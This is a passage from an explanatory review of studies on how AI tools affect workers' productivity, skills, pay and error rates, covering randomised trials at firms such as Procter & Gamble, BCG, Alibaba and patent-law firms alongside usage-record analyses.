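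### An older model as the comparison

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in November 2026, in which everybody had AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

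That is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a single task in a trial run of the method. How far ahead it puts the newer model's users depends on how quickly progress on the task levels off. Suppose the script takes an hour at first, and people with the older model get it down to 22 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and 20 minutes after eight. People with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, so they are 1.8 times as fast but only two minutes ahead at that point. If the older model's users had still been at 40 minutes then, the speed-up would be the same but the lead would be 20 minutes.

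For ordinary work, the nearest comparison comes from a US export control directive. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had already used Fable 5 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Hua compared the 297 with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

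Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied people who switched models at five other upgrades in 2026 and found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

The paper's title claims more than this. Fable 5's users were already merging 92.7% of their requests before the model came out, so the share could not have risen by more than about seven points. The standard for merging was also low. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge mostly shows that a developer decided to keep her own code, and a better model could have saved her an evening's work without changing that decision.

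The number of merged requests is more informative because it has no such ceiling. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A big jump in output in the first week after an upgrade is therefore unlikely, at least for people who chose when to switch. This result does not contradict METR's pilot, which used an older model for comparison and measured time on one demanding task.

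Comparing two models measures the difference between them rather than the effect of having AI at all. This is useful to a firm deciding whether to pay for a better assistant than the one it has, and to anyone who wants to know what a new release adds. Volunteers are also easier to find, though this may not last. In a year, programmers who now refuse to work without AI may also refuse to work with Opus 4.6, and the supplier may have withdrawn it by then.

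The comparison can't provide the total effect of AI. Multiplying speedups from separate studies gives that total only if they hold for the same people doing the same tasks. Under that condition, a model that is 1.2 times as fast as no AI and a second that is 1.8 times as fast as the first would give a total of about 2.2 times, but METR's studies differ in both people and tasks.

Comparing two models also fails to reveal any harm they share. Suppose the insurer's clerks send out 3 wrong letters in 100 when they work alone, and 4 in 100 with either the old model or the new one. An experiment that gives half the clerks the old model and the other half the new one will find no difference in mistakes, and policyholders will keep receiving one extra wrong letter in every 100.

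## Short experiments with set tasks, and tests after the AI is taken away

Programmers who refuse to give up AI for months will usually work without it for a day. Some researchers therefore write or arrange a few hours of tasks that resemble employees' normal work, and let a randomly chosen half of the employees use AI. Harrison and List would call this a framed field experiment.

The insurer could give all 200 clerks the same ten letters to answer one morning and let half the clerks use the tool. No clerk could hold back the letters she would hate to answer by hand, as METR's programmers did with some of their tasks. Experts could grade the replies without knowing which clerks had used AI. The researchers could also hide a trap in one letter, such as a policy that lapsed a week before the claim, and count how many clerks missed it. In ordinary work, that mistake might go unnoticed for months.

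However, the clerks could not choose which letters to use the tool for, and they would have no time to form good or bad habits. No policyholder would suffer from a wrong answer. Nearly everyone would try the tool because they had little else to do that morning, so the result would be closer to the effect of using the tool than to the effect of having access to it.

### One person with AI against two without

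*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. The problems came from the employees' own business units, and managers would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert graders scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones involved AI.

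| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which would save a company a day of one employee's time. AI also seemed to supply some of the missing partner's expertise. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketable ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background.

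The effect of giving AI to a pair is much less certain. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on quality than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Procter & Gamble normally develops early ideas in small mixed teams, so this comparison matters most if the company plans to keep those teams.

The proposals written with AI were also much longer, and graders may have mistaken length for thoroughness. About three quarters of the participants already had access to ChatGPT at work, so many people in the groups without AI had to give up a tool they could normally use. The experiment therefore compared working with AI to working without it, which was no longer how many of them usually worked.

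### A task chosen to mislead the model

Unlike the Procter & Gamble experiment, an earlier one at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, included a task with a known right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 758 BCG consultants each did one of two sets of tasks. Some worked without AI, some had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

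In one set, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Graders scored the GPT-4 users' answers about 30% higher than the comparison group's, or 34% higher with the introduction. The comparison group took 84 minutes to reach the last step, and the GPT-4 users took about 20 minutes less.

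The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed and tested the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
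|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI worked faster and wrote more coherent recommendations, but the recommendations were wrong more often. A partner who judged the memos by how well they read would have preferred the worse advice. The introduction to prompting may have reduced accuracy. Of the consultants who used AI, 60% of those who received the introduction were correct, compared with 70.6% of those who did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

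The experiment shows that skilled people with a bonus at stake can accept a model's wrong answer to a problem that most of them would have solved correctly alone. It doesn't show how often this happens in consulting, because the researchers chose the case to produce it. AI lowered accuracy on this case by an average of 19 percentage points. If one analysis in 50 were of this kind, AI would cause about one extra wrong answer in every 260 analyses. If one in five were, it would cause about one in every 26. A newer model might solve this case and fail on others.

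### Testing people without the tool

All of these results describe people who had access to AI. A withdrawal test shows how they perform without it. The crashes at the support desk provided such a test by accident. Performance without AI matters even to a firm that never expects to lose the tool, because clerks need some of the skills used in unaided work to notice when a draft is wrong.

Suppose the insurer's new recruits can each write 20 acceptable letters a day. Six months later, those without the tool write 28 and those with it write 34. The firm then switches the tool off, and the second group's output falls to 23. The tool raised output by six letters a day while it was on, but its users now write five fewer than the comparison group. They still write three more than when they started, so they are behind because they missed practice that would have built their skill, not because they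 lost skill they already had.

Experienced clerks could lose skill they already had. If they wrote 30 letters a day before the tool arrived and 26 after the firm removed it, while the comparison group stayed at 30, the tool would have reduced their unaided output by four letters a day. The firm needs the comparison group to measure the gap, and a test at the start to tell lost skill from skill that people never acquired.

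Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave BCG consultants data science problems that the firm would normally hand to a specialist. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training. The comparison group was trained to use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources. Consultants had 90 minutes for each of two problems. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale set by the work of data scientists.

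Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. Those consultants were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is worrying for a firm that relies on its staff to know when to distrust the tool.

The comparison group had spent the same hours practising with other resources, so the test shows only that researchers found no extra learning from ChatGPT, not that people learn nothing from working with it. The experiment involved 986 consultants, the paper gives its sample as 573, and only 487 handed in work on the problems. This dropout could have hidden some extra learning. If weaker consultants were more likely to give up when they had no ChatGPT, those left in the comparison group would have been unusually able.

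Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found a small lasting benefit for some people. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina for an online task of about 20 minutes. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in the business, and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more, which closed three quarters of the gap between them.

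Participants then had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of it without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated people showed a smaller gain that could be due to chance. So participants had not just pasted in answers they did not understand. But the questions concerned the case they had just worked on, so the test shows little about whether they would handle a new one better. Cruces and colleagues say it is not a general test of skill formation.

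Among participants with AI, those who relied on it heavily did well on the task even if they put in little effort. In the follow-up, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard. The experiment did not randomise effort, so this may mean that working hard helped people learn from the assistance, or that abler people tried harder. Cruces and colleagues cite three other experiments in which people who let AI do the thinking later performed worse without it.

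A trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 law students, published in April 2026, is more encouraging. Students who used AI early on did better after it was taken away. As Midwest Frontier AI points out, the comparison group also had AI, but only for final editing, so the trial compared two ways of using it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors who ran the trial, discusses it in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

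### Set tasks and ordinary work

Experiments with set tasks and experiments in ordinary work often show similar patterns in who gains most. Less educated people in Argentina gained more than others, as did new recruits at the support desk and poorly rated workers at Alibaba. At BCG, consultants in the lower half on a first task gained about 43%, against 17% for those in the upper half, according to Cruces and colleagues. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates that gap, because the gains are the change from AI users' scores on that first task, done without AI, to their scores on the next. The Argentine result does not have this problem because it groups people by education.

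The pattern has exceptions. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment that gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. It had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. One plausible reason is that the owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, whereas people given a set task have fewer of these decisions to make. For a similar reason, Lichtinger warns in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that AI may benefit senior workers more across a whole job, even if novices gain more on a fixed task.

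The sizes of the gains are harder to compare. Procter & Gamble's staff and BCG's consultants both used GPT-4 to develop product ideas. At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher. At BCG the gain was 1.31 points on a ten-point scale, or 2.9 standard deviations. Part of the difference comes from how the scores were calculated. Each consultant's score averaged up to 18 answers with three grades each, which cancels out much of the luck and leaves people's scores close together, so any given improvement amounts to more standard deviations. But some of the difference is probably real, because Procter & Gamble's staff were working on products they knew well, while the consultants were developing ideas for shoes and were not shoe designers.

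Several differences could explain why both gains look large compared with most results from ordinary jobs. A set task often covers only the step that AI helps with, and at Alibaba the percentage gain was much smaller for the whole chat than for that step alone. Employees in a workshop also use the tool they are given, whereas most of the developers invited at Microsoft were slow to sign up. The consultants also had GPT-4, while the support desk's assistant ran on GPT-3. Because the experiments vary in all of these ways at once, nobody can tell from them how much each difference matters.

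The length of an experiment matters most for measuring skill. Clerks lose a skill, or fail to build one, over months in which the tool does the work for them, so a 20-minute email-writing task is too short to show the effect. For a better test, the firm could switch the tool off at the end of a long workplace experiment, on a date set in advance, and give both groups the same work. That would be stronger evidence than the support desk's unplanned crashes. The firm should also leave the tool off for a few weeks, to distinguish clerks who can no longer interpret a policy from those who have only forgotten where the old templates are and will recover in days.

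### Three months with patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google. Ninety lawyers, chosen at random, received an AI writing tool for three months, and the other 43 worked without it. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026. During that time the tool changed, and its main chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that Google paid for the trial and employed every author except the economist David Autor.

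The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product after about 10 days and another after about 90. Lawyers at a separate firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the tool raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second, so the benefit did not fade as the novelty wore off. Lawyers with under seven years' experience gained more.

At the end, both groups also corrected a patent draft full of errors, this time without AI. Lawyers who had been using the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026). Senior lawyers who had used it scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it were no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer,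 but a skill-disequalizer".

Evidence from tests taken after the AI is taken away is limited. PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of a trial with 133 patent lawyers, reports that only 24 junior lawyers completed the unaided test, seven of them from the comparison group. With groups of 17 and seven, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.3 standard deviations, before any adjustment for background. The trial would probably have missed it if junior lawyers had gained as much as senior lawyers, or fallen behind by the same amount. The registered plan (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) had allowed for up to 350 participants.

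Dropout is a smaller worry. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. About a third of each group dropped out, so the tool does not seem to have caused people to leave.

The test may have favoured lawyers who knew the tool. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers used AI to generate the faulty draft. After three months of correcting a model's output, a senior lawyer may have learned to spot the errors that models tend to make. This skill is useful for supervising AI, but it is not the same as better legal judgement.

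The trial also provides little evidence about lost skill. The registered plan included correction tasks in both rounds, but by PyTorchKR's account the lawyers did one only at the end, so there is no earlier score to compare it with. More importantly, the tool was mainly for writing patents, so drafting a patent without it is the skill the lawyers were most likely to have lost. The trial didn't test this, because the lawyers who had the tool could use it for both drafting tasks.

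## Usage records, surveys and market data without random assignment

A trial with 133 patent lawyers can show whether an AI tool improves their drafts, but not how AI affects lawyers' pay or the number of lawyers firms hire. To study those questions, researchers use surveys or data that companies and governments already collect, such as software logs, tax records and app-store figures.

Usage records, surveys and market data can cover far more people than an experiment. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* summarises an analysis of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace chatbot. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT records to compare how many messages people in the same firm send, by job and seniority. Researchers can also use these sources to study tools that no randomised experiment has tested yet, and to look for effects outside the firms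 that bought the tools.

Sample size matters most for outcomes like pay, which changes for many reasons unrelated to AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that earnings changes among similar Danish workers in the two years after ChatGPT's release had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With this variation, an experiment with 1,000 workers could reliably detect only a pay effect of about 5 percentage points or more. Humlum and Vestergaard instead linked official pay records to survey answers from about 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

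### Users who already earned more

In the Danish data, people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned 4% more. Both gaps already existed in pay records from before ChatGPT. A researcher with only a survey from 2024 would not have seen this and might have concluded that chatbots raise pay.

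Programmers who take up AI also differ from their colleagues beforehand. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, early adopters had been completing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they used any AI. When Microsoft introduced coding agents in early 2026, engineers' earlier pull-request activity helped predict who would try them, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

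Difference in differences removes stable gaps of this kind, but it does not help when researchers select people to study based on their later behaviour.

### Choosing people by their later use

An August 2026 study by Microsoft researchers used records of how people work in Microsoft 365. Among people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about once per working day, actions in productivity applications rose by 21.2% and communication actions by 7.1%. The researchers used difference in differences, so the heavy users' earlier habits do not explain these increases, but the same increases could appear even if the AI had no effect.

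Suppose an AI assistant has no effect on how much office workers edit. They make 100 edits a week in documents and spreadsheets and use the AI once every 25 edits, or 80 times in 20 weeks, which is too few to count as heavy use. Some of them then get a long report to write and make 130 edits a week, which raises their AI use to 104 times in 20 weeks and makes them heavy users. If they make up 70% of the heavy users, and the other 30% are enthusiasts whose workload has not changed, the group's edits rise by an average of 21%. Workers without the AI show no change on average, so difference in differences would wrongly attribute a 21% gain to the AI.

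An event study would not reveal the problem, because the reports arrived after the tool did. In the real figures, heavy users' communication rose by only a third as much as their document work, which suggests that they had not simply become busier at everything. An AI that helps people write would produce that pattern, but so would having a long report to write. Counting actions is also a poor way to measure output, since someone who pastes in a weak draft and then repairs it may perform many actions. Collab365 Spaces rightly describes the figures as associations for heavy users, not as gains that every licence holder can expect.

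Researchers can avoid this bias by grouping people by facts that predate the tool, such as job title or earlier workload, and keeping everyone in their group, including those who rarely use the AI. The estimate will usually be smaller and harder to distinguish from zero because those people lower the average, just as they make the effect of access smaller than the effect of use.

Comparing the same person's work from week to week does not isolate the effect of AI either. A 2026 study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, cited by He and colleagues, found that 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. But an engineer who spends a week in meetings writes little code and has little reason to use a coding assistant.

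Managers using the analytics software they already have can easily mistake a correlation between AI use and output for an effect of AI. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes how Microsoft's analytics sort staff into five tiers by their Copilot use over the past 12 weeks. "Power" users, the top tier, used it in at least nine of those weeks and averaged 15 or more actions a week. A manager who finds that power users get more done may only have identified people who have more work to do or, under a usage quota, people who pad their counts.

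### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, when the main tools were Cursor and Claude Code. Developers' average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

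Everyone received the order on the same day, so there was no comparison group for it. But developers began using AI at different times, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did. This let He and colleagues estimate the effect of starting to use AI as they would in a staggered rollout, except that the developers chose their own start dates.

| How the researchers estimated the effect of using AI | Change in monthly pull requests |
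|---|---|
| Adjusting for each developer's usual output and for the order | +42% |
| Adjusting for each calendar month instead of the order | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | +18%, not significant |
| A similar method by Borusyak and colleagues | +14%, weak evidence |

He and his colleagues think the last two methods understate the effect, because output across the company rose steeply in early 2026 and these methods attribute the rise to the time period. They may be right, but the order was also in force by then and its deadline was approaching.

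Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. About 12 percentage points of it came when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with the amount of code AI had written for her. The second part, which He and colleagues themselves call an association, is much less certain because a developer who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written code.

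Even at 46%, AI would account for only about half of the doubling (in proportional terms). The rest includes the effects of the order, other changes at the company, and any benefit from AI that reached everybody in the same month, such as automated code review. With each developer's own AI use held constant, output was only about 10% higher after the order than before it. But the order also led many developers to start using AI, and the analysis attributes their gains to the tools rather than to the order. The developers who took the target most seriously may also have changed other habits in the same month they started using AI.

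The company's developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code projects begun before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

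The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the number of reversals did, because the total grew. The researchers estimate that each developer's reversals rose by about 40% while pull requests rose by 80%. People also have to notice a fault before they reverse it, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The lack of a rise in the share of reversals is therefore only weak evidence that quality held up, though it is good evidence against a sudden collapse.

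### From code to customers

Code can be merged without ending up in a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at later stages of the work, comparing developers who used AI tools with developers who did not. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

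Much of this drop is to be expected when AI speeds up only one step. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If AI makes developers 2.8 times as fast at writing code, those 36 hours shrink to 13. The release then takes 77 hours, so the team can put out 30% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could put out only 56% more, unless the other work also got faster.

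The other steps may even get slower. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others of similar size. A team in this position can let the queue grow and lose part of the gain, or review less and keep it. The company mostly took the second option, with AI reviewers taking over much of the checking.

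Downloads depend on people outside the firm. If users have time for only a limited number of apps, a new release may take its users from an older one, so a developer can gain while the market as a whole does not. AI may also have made it worthwhile to release apps that few people wanted. These releases would count as extra output in an experiment inside one firm.

Selection by use may also account for some of the drop. A developer who starts an ambitious project may adopt an AI tool and write a lot of code in the same month, whether or not the project is finished. That would inflate the figure for coding more than the figure for releases, so AI itself may have increased coding by less than 180%, and the true drop between coding and releases may be smaller.

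### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings, hours and hourly wages between chatbot users and non-users up to December 2024. Their estimates are all close to zero, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2%. That limit, from the March 2026 version of the study, is looser than the one in the 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which reported effects smaller than 1% for Denmark, but the conclusion is much the same. Employment also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, even for workers early in their careers.

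These results are compatible with real gains on individual tasks. At the insurer, a 60% cut in drafting time saved just under 4% of each clerk's week. If the clerks use that time for other work, their recorded hours stay the same. If the insurer passes on a third of the gain as higher wages, pay rises by a little over 1%, an increase too small for the Danish study to distinguish from zero.

In the survey, about 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some of the other tasks were due to AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly dealing with students who used it.

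Small time savings can't fully explain the lack of an effect on pay, because Humlum and Vestergaard found none even among people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Fixed pay scales might explain this for teachers, but software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is more flexible, showed no significant effect either. The estimates for single occupations are less precise. Employers may not notice the gain, or workers may accept the same pay for easier work. Some of the reported savings may also not be real, since the programmers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI sped them up.

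A comparison between users and non-users would also miss any effect shared by both groups, such as chatbots lowering pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which makes a large shared loss unlikely.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users after ChatGPT's release. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few switched to affect the average. It is unclear whether the chatbot use or the change of occupation came first, because someone who has just started an unfamiliar job has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The data end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about agents like those the software company was using by 2026.

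### Checking records against an experiment

A firm can test whether its records give the right answer by also running an experiment. It estimates the tool's effect once using the random assignment and once from the records alone, ignoring the assignment, and compares the two estimates. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde made this kind of comparison for an American job-training programme. He replaced the randomised comparison group with people from national surveys, and many of the resulting estimates were far from the experimental one.

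In the invented firm with 500 licences, regular users spent more time on email than everyone else, although the experiment showed that the tool saved compliers four hours a week. Suppose that, after adjusting for each worker's earlier email hours, the same comparison shows regular users saving nearly four hours. The firm then has some reason to trust this adjustment a year later, when everyone has a licence and there is no random comparison group. It should repeat the check if the tool changes much, because different people may then become the heavy users.

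Checking usage records against an experiment is informative only if the experiment is precise. Microsoft provides a near example. Heilman and colleagues' records show 40% more pull requests in weeks of heavy use, and Microsoft's randomised trial of GitHub Copilot put the estimated effect of use at 22%. The trial's interval ran from −21% to +65%, so it was consistent with the 40% figure but also with almost any other plausible figure from the records, including zero. The trial also tested a much older version of the tool.

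Researchers can also use a random draw to find a better comparison group. In their early report on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Dillon and colleagues compared regular users with similar workers whom the experiment had left without a licence. Those workers had not turned the tool down, unlike most non-users in ordinary records. The researchers still had to judge which of them would have become regular users, which depends partly on new tasks, such as writing a long report, that nobody can predict from past habits.

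Where everyone already has the tool, a firm can randomise encouragement instead of access. It might send reminders or offer training to a random half of its staff, then compare both halves using its ordinary records. Nobody loses access, and the firm can calculate the effect of use in the usual way and under the usual assumptions, but only for people who used the tool because they were encouraged.

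## Field experiments that measure errors and human supervision

Companies usually know more about how much their staff produce than about how much of it is wrong. An insurer can count its clerks' letters the day they are sent, but it learns that a letter was wrong only if a policyholder complains or an auditor happens to pick it, perhaps months later. Most workplace experiments rely on records like these, so their results provide little evidence about safety. The main outcome for Cui and colleagues was the number of completed coding tasks, so a change with a security flaw counted as much as a sound one.

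Even experiments that companies call safety tests may not measure errors. Meta ran four experiments on an AI tool that writes fixes for problems raised in code reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), the first two were "safety" experiments, meant to check that reviews did not take longer and that engineers accepted the fixes. Both measures would have improved if an engineer quickly accepted a faulty fix.

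Complaints can be misleading too, because an AI tool may change how easily people notice a mistake. Suppose the insurer's clerks send 30 wrong letters in 1,000 without the tool, and policyholders notice the mistake in half of them and complain, making 15 complaints. With the tool, the clerks send 40 wrong letters, but these are so well written that policyholders notice the mistake in only 30% of them. Complaints then fall by a fifth, to 12, even though errors have risen by a third.

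The insurer could avoid this by having experts check every letter in a random sample from each group, without knowing which clerks had the tool. That is expensive, and few employers have done it. Others have at least measured outcomes that tend to get worse when something goes wrong.

### An AI agent with human supervisors

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that answered customers itself, seven months after testing an assistant that gave its workers suggested replies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that 302 randomly chosen workers had the agent from 15 to 31 August, while 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the test.

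The agent handled only "eligible" chats, which concerned standard problems and made up 5.8% of the total. It identified the problem, asked the customer questions and applied the company's standard solutions. A worker supervised each of these chats while serving other customers. Two algorithms also monitored the chats, one for signs that the customer was getting upset and the other for signs that the problem had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either could hand the chat to the worker, who could also take over at any time.

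The table shows the effects of giving workers the agent, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The changes in length are converted from logarithms, so they differ slightly from the percentages in the paper.

| Effect on | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% (−21% to −10%) | −2% (−3% to −0.4%) | −3% (−4% to −2%) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.3 points (−0.5 to +1.1) |
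| Customer rating, out of 5 | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |

Customers who got the agent were clearly less satisfied, but there were too few of them to noticeably lower the average rating. The last column alone therefore suggests faster service with no loss of quality. If the agent had handled half of all chats with the same effects, the average rating would have dropped by about 0.16 points.

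The agent probably left a few more customers with an unsolved problem, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on whether problems were solved. The best estimate is that repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points in eligible chats, and the data are compatible with a rise of 5 points. When the researchers analysed the same data by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

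A test of the agent alone would have missed the improvement in the other chats. When the agent handled some of their customers, workers switched away from the remaining chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Pay may have contributed. According to Wang and colleagues, workers earned a quality bonus on these chats but only a flat rate for each eligible chat, so they had a reason to focus on the chats that paid a bonus.

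The experiment is strong evidence that customers were less satisfied with a human-supervised agent than with a human worker on the same kinds of problem. It cannot show how much the supervisors helped, because no customers dealt with an unsupervised agent.

### When supervisors stepped in

To study the interventions, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended. They matched each with a similar chat from the comparison group, where workers handled everything themselves.

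| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Worker took over after an alert about a technical limit | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Worker took over after an alert about an upset customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |

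When the agent reached a technical limit, workers took longer than usual but preserved the quality of service. When the customer was already upset, workers did much worse. They also seemed to make less effort, sending 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. Workers took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 58% after technical alerts, according to a language model's scoring of the transcripts. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they had already lost. But alerts about upset customers came later in the chat, so there may have been less left to say.

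Workers who took over by choice usually did so earlier, and their customers were less dissatisfied than those who were upset before anyone stepped in. The researchers' conclusion that early intervention works better is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it randomised which workers had the agent, not which customers became upset or when a worker stepped in.

Matching can't fully correct for this. The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the worker's record and the mood of the customer's first message, among other things, but nobody can tell from a first message who will be upset ten minutes later. Suppose one customer in ten gets upset whoever serves them, and upset customers give a rating of 2 while the rest give 4. The agent's chats with upset customers would average 2, while the matched chats would average 3.8 because nine in ten of those customers stayed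 calm. The agent would appear to lower ratings by 1.8 points even if it were as good as a worker. Some of the 0.93-point drop may have arisen this way. Workers may also have chosen to take over the chats they thought they could rescue, which would make early intervention look better than it is.

Alibaba could test how the timing of handovers affects ratings by randomising the alerts. If the algorithm handed over a random half of the chats at the first sign of annoyance and the other half later, any difference in ratings would be an effect of timing.

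Multiplying each group's share of chats by its drop in ratings suggests that about two thirds of the total loss in satisfaction came from chats the agent finished alone. In these chats, neither the algorithms nor the worker saw a problem, so they should have been the easy ones. The customers did not come back more often, and Wang and colleagues think they disliked the agent's way of communicating. A company that judged its agent by the number of alerts would have counted all of these chats as successes. However, the ratings cover only 17% of chats, and nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct.

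### Warnings to clinicians in Kenya

Doctors did check the work in a study at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that the officer could open, or a red warning that the officer had to acknowledge. Unlike at Alibaba, where a person supervised the AI, the AI here checked the officer's work, and the officer decided whether to act on the warning.

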